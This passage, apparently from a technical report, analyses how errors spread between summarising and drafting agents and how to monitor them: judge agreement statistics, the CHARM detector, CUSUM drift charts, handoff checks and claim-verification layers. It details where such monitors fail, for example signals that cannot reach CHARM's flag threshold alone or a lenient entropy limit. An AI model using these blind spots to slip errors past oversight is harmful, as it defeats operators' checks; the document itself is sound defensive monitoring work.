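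- The summary and the drafting agent's complete input.
- The first draft, the final letter and any human edits.
- The version of every model and prompt, including those used for judging, together with their settings.

The log should also show whether the summarising agent worked from the source record or from an earlier summary, since Liu found that repeated summarising caused much of the loss in a chain of game-playing agents. It should also show how each text reached the agent that used it, because a check on new summaries would miss an old one that reaches the drafting agent through memory. Wang and colleagues tested four such routes, including summaries that an agent writes directly and stored text that a later agent retrieves from memory.

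An operator who doesn't save the intermediate steps may be unable to investigate a failure later. Of the 33,583 runs that Gurram rescored, 12,673 had records of only the final answer and the number of steps, so Gurram had to leave them out of the main analysis of how errors spread. Scoring from answers alone was also more lenient, accepting 49.4% of the 1,040 runs scored both ways, compared with 41.5% under the full check.

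Full logs take up storage and copy confidential material. A log that contains the email marked "for the legal team only" needs the same access limits as the contract file. Operators also need a service that lets them read the handoff, and OpenAI's encrypted compaction does not allow this.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses these faults

Most software monitoring tracks response times and error messages. A summarising agent takes no longer to write "60 days" than "90 days", and neither produces an error message. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped an agent after its second tool or formatting error. It stopped 3.2% of runs on 374 tasks with a wrong but correctly formatted value inserted, and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without that value.

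Format validity can even improve as the evidence gets worse, as it did in the consumer-complaints experiment. A fluency score on the final letter has a similar weakness, because the letter may read more smoothly without "unaudited estimate" and a grader without the contract file has no reason to object. These signals are still useful for finding outages and broken templates.

A fall in wrong answers can also mislead if the system answers less often. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026), the earlier version of Gurram's paper, reported that a monitor reduced hallucination by 23 percentage points. The revised analysis found that the monitor had declined a third of the tasks. Wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of all tasks, but declining the same number at random would have reduced them to 37.1%. Only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which tasks to decline.

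### How far to trust an automated judge

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa (κ), which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each pass 80% of summaries and give the same verdict on 80%. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, by chance, so κ is only 0.375.

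Gurram compared language-model judges with the majority verdict of three annotators. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, κ ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Changing only the prompt shifted a judge's κ by 0.23 to 0.39. The annotators did not have the correct answers, so these values measure agreement with the annotators, not accuracy.

A second test shows how a judge can miss damage. Gurram replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but plausible one, such as Manchester instead of London, and compared the result with a normal run of the same task. The comparison covered 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models.

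| Scoring method | Wrong without the inserted value | Wrong with it | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks tool results | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 |
| Majority of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | 2.5 |

The judges marked most answers wrong even in normal runs, which left little room to detect an increase. They also had only the task descriptions, so the result does not show how well a judge would do with the full source record, but it is a strong reason not to judge a letter without the contract file. The size of the increase also depends on the software that ran the agents, which did not show them the format each tool required.

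The revised paper also withdrew its earlier estimate that an inserted error had a probability of about 0.62 of leading to a wrong answer. Gurram found that the method for tracing errors through the stages did not measure propagation, partly because whether an intermediate result counted as a failure could depend on whether the final answer was wrong.

Finding the source of an error is harder than deciding whether one exists. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 agent runs, 443 of which ended in a hallucinated answer. They define the responsible step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would make the final answer right. Given a whole run at once, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified that step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing.

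GPT-5 did slightly better, at 42.7%, when it read the run one step at a time, but this took about 3.4 times as many tokens. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on errors in tool use. The abstract gives that average as the best model's score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%.

Liu and colleagues excluded runs on which four model judges agreed, so the remaining runs were harder than an ordinary sample. People also found the task difficult, initially agreeing on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases. The runs averaged 7.6 steps, and accuracy fell as they got longer, so a chain with one summary and one draft may be easier to diagnose. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

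Agreement between judges built on the same model is weak evidence that they are right. Chu's two readers were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, and their κ with each other was at least 0.82. When Chu marked 60 items without seeing their verdicts, Chu's κ with the readers was 0.38. A company should therefore compare its judge with people who have read the source record, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt.

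### CHARM's 89.4% detection rate

CHARM combines several automatic signals to detect cascades as they happen. One component compares each stage's output with the retrieved evidence (a₁), another measures shifts in meaning between stages (a₂), and a third looks for unexpected rises in the model's confidence (a₃). Each score runs from 0 to 1, and CHARM raises a flag when:

0.4a₁ + 0.4a₂ + 0.2a₃ ≥ 0.55

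No component can reach the threshold alone. Suppose "60 days" completely contradicts the contract (a₁ = 1) but barely changes the overall meaning (a₂ = 0.1), and the model's confidence stays the same (a₃ = 0). The total is 0.44, so CHARM would not flag the error.

Mishra measured the 89.4% detection rate on 1,500 question-answering runs with GPT-4o, using deliberately inserted errors. The methods included replacing a search result with a false document and removing words such as "possibly". An error counted as detected if CHARM raised a flag no later than one stage after the insertion. Mishra tuned the thresholds on separate examples from the same datasets, so performance on contracts could differ.

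CHARM also flagged 5.3% of clean runs. The paper reports 500 clean runs, but the groups it lists add up to 600. If 50 of 1,000 live runs contained a cascade, CHARM's detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 45 correct flags and 50 false ones. The full system added an average of 215 milliseconds per stage.

In a small test, CHARM flagged 38 (76%) of 50 runs that had gone wrong without an inserted error. In the 12 it missed, the errors appeared only in the final stage. None of the insertion methods removed a whole condition such as board approval, so the 89.4% figure is weak evidence of how well CHARM would detect that kind of omission.

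### Guidance from AWS

Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, recommends checking an agent's output against its original context before storing it in shared memory. It advises against relying on the agent's own statements of uncertainty and suggests using a second model to judge important outputs. Operators should keep logs that let them trace a false statement to the step that produced it, and should warn any agents that may have read it.

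This advice comes from a vendor, is built around the vendor's own products, and gives no error rates for the checks it recommends. Its ten steps focus on fabricated or inconsistent content, and none explicitly tests whether an output has left out something the next agent needs. A company that followed them could catch the error in the 60-day notice period and still miss that the board-approval condition was left out.

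## How many cases a monitor needs before it can raise an alarm

Suppose 4% of the summaries that reach the drafting agent contain a fault that would make the letter wrong, and that share then doubles to 8%. An auditor who checks 25 summaries against their contract files will find, on average, one faulty summary before the change and two after it. Chance alone often produces a difference that small, so the operator needs to work out how many audits would make an alarm credible.

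### A baseline from the first weeks

A drift monitor compares the present with an earlier period, so the company has to start auditing in the first days of deployment. A few months later, the provider may have withdrawn the original model, and the company may no longer have the source records. *Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) describes software that merges several agents' calls to save tokens and has an observe-only mode, in which operators collect quality scores before they let the software change anything.

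A short baseline gives an imprecise estimate of the defect rate. If the company finds 22 defective summaries in its first 550 audits, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could be from about 2.7% to 6.0% (95% interval).

Comparing a chain's defect rate with its baseline cannot show that the chain was poor from the start. If 12% of summaries are defective in the first month and 12% a year later, the comparison will raise no alarm. The company therefore also needs an absolute standard, such as the highest defect rate it would accept.

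Some checks need no baseline. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, checked the totals that agents stated by recalculating them from the tool results the agents had received. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 sound runs. A monitor trained on healthy runs, which needs a new baseline for each deployment, caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17% of sound runs. But recalculation finds only errors in the arithmetic or its inputs, so it would not catch a missing board-approval condition.

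### Comparing two periods

The simplest test compares the defect rate in two periods. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of audits needed in each period is about:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, so an unchanged chain would fail the test one time in 20. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, so the test would detect a real rise to 8% four times in five. The result is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550 audits in each period.

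Each period lasts about 28 days at 20 audits a day, or five and a half days at 100. A larger baseline helps a little, since 2,000 early audits would reduce the number needed later to about 400.

These figures assume that the rise happens exactly when the second period begins. If it happens halfway through that period, the period's average is 6%, and the chance of detecting the change falls from 80% to about 33%.

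Repeating the test every day adds another chance of a false alarm each time. To check whether a model judge had changed, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a rolling test at the 5% level after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged streams built from one dataset and 67% of those built from another.

### A running total

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is designed for continuous checking. Hospitals use it to monitor surgeons, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the version for outcomes that are either good or bad. Each audit changes a running total by the logarithm of a ratio, which compares how likely the result is at the higher defect rate and at the baseline rate:

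- A defective summary adds ln(0.08 / 0.04) = 0.693.
- A sound summary subtracts 0.043, because ln(0.92 / 0.96) = −0.043.

The total never falls below zero. Without this floor, a long run with few defects would build up a large negative total, and later defects would take a long time to cancel it. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit, here 4.

| Audits | Result | Change | Total afterwards |
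|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | All sound | None, because the total is already zero | 0 |
| 13 | Defective | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 14–23 | All sound | −0.426 | 0.268 |
| 24 | Defective | +0.693 | 0.961 |
| 25–29 | All sound | −0.213 | 0.748 |
| 30 | Defective | +0.693 | 1.441 |

On the chart, about 16 sound summaries cancel out one defect. Starting from zero, the chart needs at least six defects to reach the alarm limit, so one bad summary can't trigger an alarm.

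Two averages describe its performance: the number of audits until it detects a real rise, and the number between false alarms when nothing has changed. At a defect rate of 8%, the total rises by an average of 0.08 × 0.693 − 0.92 × 0.0426, or 0.0163 per audit. At 4%, the same calculation gives a fall of 0.0131. For an alarm limit h, the standard approximations are:

Audits to detection ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / 0.0163

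Audits between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.0131

With h at 4, these give about 185 and 3,800. Raising the limit makes false alarms much rarer and detection somewhat slower.

| Alarm limit | Audits to detection | Audits between false alarms | Days to detection at 20 audits a day | Days between false alarms at 20 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 126 | 1,200 | 6 | 61 |
| 4 | 185 | 3,800 | 9 | 189 |
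| 5 | 246 | 10,800 | 12 | 542 |
| 7.5 | 399 | 137,000 | 20 | 6,850 |

At 100 audits a day, a monitor with a limit of 4 would detect the rise in about two days but raise a false alarm every 38 days, so a company doing this many audits should probably use a higher limit. A company can instead fix the chance of a false alarm over a year and find the limit by simulation, as *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) does for hospitals. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, at 20 audits a day, the approximations give a limit of about 7.5.

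The calculations rest on several assumptions:

- The true baseline is exactly 4%, and the rate jumps straight to 8%.
- The total is at zero when the rate changes. If it is already higher, detection is faster.
- Audits are independent. If one supplier's unusual contracts all fail together, false alarms will be more frequent.
- The total stops exactly at 4. In practice, the last defect usually carries it past the limit, and allowing for this raises the two averages to about 200 and 4,800.
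- The auditor makes no mistakes.

An error in the baseline can do the most harm. If the true rate was 6% all along, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 500 audits. The chart's 185 audits aren't directly comparable with the fixed test's 550, because the chart starts with a known baseline and has a different risk of false alarms.

The chart can also enforce an absolute standard, because its reference rate doesn't have to come from the company's own results. If the company sets the reference rate at 4%, the highest rate it will accept, a chain that starts at 12% will set off the alarm after about 80 audits on average.

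### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge can check far more summaries than people can, but its mistakes blur the change. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of defective summaries that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of sound summaries that it passes. If the true defect rate is θ, the rate the judge reports is:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true error rate of 4% appears as 8%, because 3.2% of summaries are flagged correctly and 4.8% wrongly. A true rate of 8% appears as 11%. The reported rate therefore rises by 3 percentage points instead of 4, and from a higher starting point, so detecting the rise takes about 1,500 judged summaries in each period instead of the 550 needed with an error-free judge. A CUSUM chart set to give the same 3,800 summaries between false alarms would need about 395 instead of 185.

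Solving the equation for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For a reported rate of 11%, this gives (0.11 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 8%. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost precision, and it becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. In *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents*, a panel of three model judges caught 56 of 62 wrong answers but passed only 19 of 38 correct ones. With those error rates, a true rate of 4% would appear as 51.6%, and a true rate of 8% as 53.2%. Detecting that difference would take about 15,000 judgements in each period.

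The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from summaries that people have also checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from this step in the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the judge alone checks n = 2,000 summaries, and people check another m₀ = 200 sound summaries and m₁ = 50 defective ones. The corrected rate of 4% then has a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it from 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so the margin would fall to 2.1 points if people checked 2,000 sound summaries.

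Mixing human and model labels can still save work. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), a method that relied partly on a model with 81.56% accuracy saved about 70% of the true labels, but it needed 8,943 sessions to reach a standard that took 3,045 with perfect labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that adding model labels to a few human ones shortened the average time to an alarm in a question-answering test, while false alarms stayed below the 15% target.

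### Checking the judge over time

The correction still works when the share of defective summaries changes, because it accounts for the judge's two kinds of error separately, but it fails if the error rates themselves change. Suppose the provider updates the judge model and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 92%. A true defect rate of 4% now appears as 10.9%, and the old correction adjusts this to 7.8%. The company would see its estimated defect rate almost double, although the summaries had not become worse.

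New material can have the same effect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of peer-review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The larger set included comparisons between human reviewers, which the labelled set did not. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carried over "plausible but untested".

Li's method detects a changed judge by repeatedly giving it the same human-labelled items. Changes in the agents or the incoming material can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. The method also keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below a chosen level (10% in the experiments), however long monitoring continues, whereas a CUSUM chart with a fixed limit will eventually raise one.

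Li tested the method on 1,200-item streams built from two public datasets, and replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash after item 300. With 200 labelled items, and the judge rescoring one of them after every 5 new items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 labelled items and one rescoring for every 20 new items, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The new judge was more lenient, so the replacement couldn't have set off the alarm for falling quality.

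A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test of the method because it made the agents look worse. At its best setting, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and wrongly attributed it to the agents in the other 10. In half of these runs, the agents' quality had fallen too, but the method reports only a judge change when both alarms occur close together. An operator who repairs the judge should therefore check the agents again.

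Even two good judges can give different scores. In Ray's tests, Claude Opus gave a nearly identical pair of outputs a score of 0.725, while GPT-4o gave it about 0.90. Ray's software required 0.75, so changing the judge could have turned a pass into a failure.

### Getting an alarm sooner

Comparing an old and a new summarising agent takes fewer cases if both run on the same files, as with a benchmark. Suppose that on 5% of the files only the new version fails, and on 1% only the old one does. The new version's defect rate is then 4 percentage points higher, and about 290 files are enough to detect the difference, compared with 550 per version if the two run in separate periods on different files.

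Auditing more of the riskiest files also helps if the damage is concentrated there. Suppose 20% of contracts have amendments. Their defect rate rises from 8% to 28% while the rate for other contracts stays at 3%, so the overall rate rises from 4% to 8%. By the earlier formula, about 55 audits of amended contracts in each period would reveal the change. A company that audits 20 random files a day needs about two weeks to reach that number, but if it devotes half its audits to amended contracts, it needs under six days. To estimate the overall rate, it must weight the two groups by their true shares of all files, 20% and 80%.

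The two groups also need separate counts. When quality fell slightly in one category of Li's streams, a monitor with separate counts detected the drop, but a monitor of the overall score never did at any of three sampling rates.

Separate counts also create more opportunities for false alarms. If the company tests 20 file types at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each group at 0.25% (5% divided by 20) would correct for this, but the amended contracts would then need about 105 audits in each period instead of 55. The company should therefore track a few groups that matter to the letter, chosen before it sees the results.

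### A changed agent or changed material

An alarm doesn't identify its cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts, users, retrieved documents and the model itself among the reasons a deployed system can change. To tell these causes apart, the company should first confirm that the judge still gives the same verdicts on old summaries that people have checked. It can then replay contract files stored during the baseline period.

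The most informative test is to run the old and current summarising agents on both stored and new files. This invented example shows the number of defective summaries in 300 files.

| Cause of the alarm | Old agent, stored files | Current agent, stored files | Old agent, new files | Current agent, new files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got worse | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| The new files are harder | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
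| The current agent handles only the new files badly | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Running the current agent on the stored files identifies the first cause but can't distinguish the other two. To distinguish those, the company needs to run the old agent, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model. Real counts would also vary by chance, so small differences between cells mean little.

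A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart accounts for a common change, a shift in the mix of easy and hard files. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes how the medical version weights each outcome by the patient's own risk. Suppose the expected defect rate is 8% for summaries of amended contracts and 3% for summaries of ordinary ones. A chart designed to detect a doubling in the odds of a defect would add 0.616 for a defective summary of an amended contract and 0.664 for one of an ordinary contract. Sound summaries would subtract 0.077 and 0.030, respectively. An increase in amended contracts would not by itself raise the total, but the letters would still contain more errors, so the company also needs the unadjusted rate.

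### Reports from working systems

Li's experiments used prepared datasets, and the available accounts of working systems cover what automated checks miss more than how quickly a chart raises an alarm. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports on four weeks of automated release checks covering more than 20 internal versions. No version that passed the checks later triggered a rollback. The paper describes this as stability under the gate's own criteria, so it gives little assurance about faults outside them.

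Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared automated checks with human review of their company's deployed food-ordering agent. In 100 generated test conversations, the automated checks flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate when the checks never flag anything.

The model judge behind the gate detected many of the problems and wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and violations of fixed rules, so none of the notes counted. A CUSUM chart of the gate's results would have stayed at zero.

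*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes another working agent system, in which 4,286 tests and 827 other checks passed during most of the silent failures. For half an hour each week, a person looked at the product from a user's point of view and kept finding more failures than the automated checks did. A daily review by a language model also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs, one of which made it report a truncation that had not happened.

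## Checks and repairs at the handoff, and what they cost

A monitor can show that more letters are going wrong, but to stop a faulty one, a company needs a handoff check and a way to act on its result. The check tests each summary against the source record before the drafting agent reads it.

### One checker in three arrangements

Singh and Pawar tested such checks in their chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, using the same 346 altered figures as before. The checker was again a program that compared numbers. The chain ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and produced 140 financial reports under each of three arrangements. The first had no checks, and the second ran the checker once, after the reviewer had finished. The third ran it at all three handoffs and attached a note telling the next agent to use the corrected figure.

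| Measure | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The end check could hardly have lowered survival, because it could not change the report and no agent received its findings. The first two arrangements were in effect the same chain run twice. Chance could easily explain the difference of 2.3 percentage points (eight figures) between them.

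Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. They describe placement as the only variable, but the arrangements also differed in whether the checker could trigger a correction. A fair test of timing would let the end check send the report back for revision. Early checks might still do better, because errors become harder to find after calculation and rewriting, but Singh and Pawar did not run that comparison.

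The experiment does show that checks with corrections can remove many errors. Of the 210 altered figures that survived without checks, 163 disappeared when the checker ran at every handoff. Another nine survived only in the checked chain. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the labels on these two counts.)

A live system would probably do worse, because this checker had reference figures, including those in the researcher's unaltered text. A company checking a contract summary has no correct earlier version to compare it with, so its checker would have to find the notice clause in the contract file.

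### Why the escape rates cannot be multiplied

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting survival. The escape rate at each handoff is the share of the altered figures that the checker did not catch there, and the formula multiplies the three rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive, while the measured share was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to the checker missing figures that an agent had rounded or reformatted. But the escape rates already include the checker's misses.

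The rates can't be multiplied together, because each covers all 346 figures rather than only the errors that earlier checks missed, and the checks mostly caught the same figures. The first check caught 75.4% of the figures, or 261, and all three together caught 76.9%, or 266. The second and third checks found only 5 of the 85 figures that the first had missed, whereas independent checks would have found about 48. When the program fails on a figure because of its format, it will often fail on that figure again in a later check.

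The formula also assumes that every altered figure that escapes the checks reaches the final report. In the test, 23.1% of the altered figures escaped all three checks, but only 16.2% appeared in the final reports. Agents leave out some figures without being prompted, and the unchecked chain left out nearly 40% of them. The formula's two faults partly cancel out, so its prediction is closer to the measured result than its assumptions justify.

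Singh and Pawar recommend putting the first check right after the researcher, where it catches the most errors. But catching an error there did not immediately remove it. The analyst's text still contained 70.2% of the altered figures, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked chain. The share fell to 24.6% only in the writer's text, after a second round of notes. A chain with one summary and one draft has only one handoff, so the 22-point difference in the analyst's text may better indicate what one check can achieve.

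### Lost corrections and noisy quality ratings

The number checks needed no extra model calls and added about 0.9 seconds per report, while each agent took 3 to 5 seconds. Most of the added time came from a limit on how often the system could send requests.

Singh and Pawar found one false alarm in 266 interventions. Because 266 is also the number of altered figures the checker caught, the total may leave out correct figures it wrongly flagged elsewhere in the text.

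In 87 of the 266 cases (32.7%), the altered figure disappeared but the next agent did not pass on the correct one. After such a check, the contract letter would omit the notice period instead of stating a false one. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next agent the correct value explicitly, although elsewhere they say the notes already contain corrected figures. A company could correct the number in the summary itself instead of relying on the agent to do it.

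They also report that quality fell by 0.51 points, from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with checks at every handoff. But the end check could not alter the text, so reports from the chain with that check should have been about as good as those from the unchecked chain, which scored 4.16. If two runs of the same chain can differ by 0.28 points, the fall of 0.23 from 4.16 to 3.93 is not reliable evidence that checks at every handoff lower quality.

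Leaving out a figure probably still weakens a report somewhat, because it can leave a gap in the argument. But the ratings measured internal consistency, not agreement with the company filings, so a fluent report with a false cost could score higher than an accurate one with a missing figure.

### Checking every claim against a record

The claim-lineage layer designed by Xie and colleagues works on statements as well as numbers. It intercepts each message between agents and uses GPT-4o-mini to split it into single claims. A small entailment model then compares each claim with a record of claims that the system has already confirmed:

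- If the claim follows from the record, the layer passes it on.
- If the claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it drops the claim.
- If the record doesn't settle the matter, the fastest mode passes the claim on with a warning. The balanced mode looks for outside evidence if the claim comes from an influential agent, such as one that summarises. The strict mode does so for every such claim.

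The system would probably treat "60 days" as unsettled at first, because it would have no confirmed notice period. The balanced or strict mode could correct the figure if the outside evidence included the contract. Like other checks of individual claims, neither mode would detect the missing board approval.

Xie and colleagues planted one false claim per run, worded either plainly, as company policy, or as a security warning. They tested each defence in 1,080 runs across three agent frameworks.

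| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Usable output free of the false claim | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail, an existing message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim-lineage layer, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim-lineage layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
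| Claim-lineage layer, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail often kept the false claim out of the final output by preventing any usable output, so the two percentages need separate columns.

According to the paper, each mode of the layer prevents final spread in at least 89% of runs on average. But in one combination of framework and wording, the fastest mode succeeded in only 58.3% of runs. The averages include plainly worded claims, which rarely spread even without a defence. For the other two wordings, the three modes succeeded in about 86%, 90% and 93% of runs.

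In a related test, a run without any defence used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. The layer used roughly three to eight times as many tokens and took about four to five times as long. Blocking was essential, because without it, and with detection still on, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence. That version still used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended run.

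Xie and colleagues report how often the entailment model accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't support, but not how often the layer blocks a true claim. The small model they used accepted 2.3% of unsupported claims and took 148 milliseconds, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5% and took 684 milliseconds. The percentages fit a test of only about 52 claims, so both rates are rough.

### Using disagreement as a warning

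A company without reference figures or a store of confirmed claims can still check an agent's answers for signs of uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes HASSUM, a system in which a central agent gives subtasks to worker agents. When a worker answers, HASSUM generates four more answers to the same prompt and measures how well the five agree. If they disagree too much, the central agent can ask again, switch to another worker or consult several.

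HASSUM uses two measures of agreement. Semantic density is the average similarity between numerical representations of the answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning:

H = −Σᵢ p(Cᵢ) ln p(Cᵢ)

Here p(Cᵢ) is the share of answers with meaning Cᵢ. In the experiments, the system accepted an answer if density was at least 0.8 and entropy at most 1.1.

This entropy limit is lenient. Suppose a summarising agent reads the contract five times and gives the notice period as 90 days twice, 60 days twice and 30 days once. The entropy is 2 × 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.055, so the answer passes. Five answers exceed the limit only if they have at least four different meanings. Density might also miss the disagreement, because the sentences are identical except for the number.

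The table shows the benchmarks on which accuracy changed by more than three percentage points.

| Task | With the uncertainty measures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need implicit reasoning (StrategyQA) | 78% | 70% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 41% | 19% |
| Refusing harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 61% | 25% |
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 55% | 47% |
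| Combining facts from several documents (MuSiQue) | 45% | 55% |
| Combining facts from several documents (HotpotQA) | 54% | 68% |

The two tasks where results got worse are the most similar to drafting from a source record. Asking again on these tasks corrected few wrong answers and changed many right ones. Knowlton and colleagues ran most configurations only once, on 100 to 500 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

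Using just one of the measures gave worse results on StrategyQA than using neither. *Building More Reliable Multi-Agent Systems with Semantic Uncertainty* (2026), from Cognizant, one of the organisations behind the work, gives scores of 66% with density alone, 64% with entropy alone and 70% with neither.

The method also misses errors that an agent makes consistently. In one run that used only the entropy measure, a worker named the wrong founder of the University of Pittsburgh, and its answers agreed closely enough to pass. A summarising agent that omits the board-approval clause every time would produce five matching summaries.

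Each worker answer needs four extra generations, and each retry needs five more. In one example, small models used about 30 generations, answering "No" for six rounds before the central agent accepted it. GPT-5.4 passed in one round. Knowlton and colleagues describe false alarms that spoiled correct reasoning but don't report a false-alarm rate or the total delay and token use.

### Changing what the summary contains

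Other remedies change the handoff itself. The table applies five of them to the contract letter.

| Remedy | Wrong notice period | Missing board approval | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link each claim to a clause | Easier to check | No claim to link | Checking the links |
| Let the drafting agent consult the contract | Correctable if the agent looks | Correctable if the agent looks | Longer prompts or extra searches |
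| Use a summary with fixed fields | No direct effect | An empty "approvals" field shows the gap | Designing fields for each type of document |
| Write each summary from the full record | Old mistakes are less likely to persist | Each new summary is another chance to include it | Rereading the record |
| Use fewer handoffs | Fewer chances of an error | Fewer chances of a loss | More work for the remaining agents |

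A link could consist of a clause number and a short quotation. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the clause, but a model or a person must still judge whether they support the claim. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that verify citations, found that language models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based programs, which check an entry for a fraction of a cent. Running a model as an agent raised the cost a further two to five times without a proportional gain. Because of false alarms, *HALLMARK* recommends model checks mainly where many citations are wrong or a person will review the flagged ones.

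These costs are for citations and may differ for contract clauses. A correct link can also point to a clause that an amendment has replaced. Singh and Pawar did not compare links or structured handoffs with their number checks.

When KC and Budathoki had coding agents take over unfinished work, summaries with fixed fields did not clearly work better than free-form ones. The table gives the share of the 181 cases that were solved and the total prompt tokens the successor used, in millions.

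| Material given to the successor | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 1.63 | 42.5%, 0.74 | 34.3%, 3.94 |
| Files and full log | 52.5%, 0.81 | 49.2%, 0.30 | 49.2%, 1.66 |
| Files and free-form summary | 51.4%, 0.60 | 44.2%, 0.32 | 43.6%, 2.30 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8%, 0.66 | 43.6%, 0.32 | 44.8%, 2.30 |

With the full log, the successor's first prompt was about 87,000 characters, almost nine times as long as with a summary or note. But Gemma and Devstral used fewer tokens overall with the log, because they needed fewer steps to finish. A drafting agent that writes a letter in one step has no later steps to save, so giving it the whole contract file would only increase token use. Letting it open the clauses named in the summary could be a compromise that uses fewer tokens.

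*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) illustrates the benefit of keeping evidence available. One system lost a condition essential to its task. Another solved the same task with agents that passed evidence to one another, consulted saved files and checked the answer before finishing. A single case cannot show which of these differences mattered.

### Avoiding or rewriting summaries

A system can also delete old material without summarising all of it. In *Beyond Compaction* (2026), Semenov and Dorofeev have the agent label each part of its work as exploration or action, and record which actions relied on which exploration. When the history grows too long, a fixed procedure deletes the oldest completed actions first, but never the user's messages. A user's instruction such as "no notice without board approval" would therefore remain word for word.

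The procedure makes no model calls, but the agent must make an extra tool call at the start and end of each part. A wrong label can make the system delete something the agent still needs. Each deletion also changes text that the provider could otherwise reuse from its cache, so frequent deletions can cost more than running without a cache. The agent still writes a short description of what it learned from each exploration, and that description can introduce errors.

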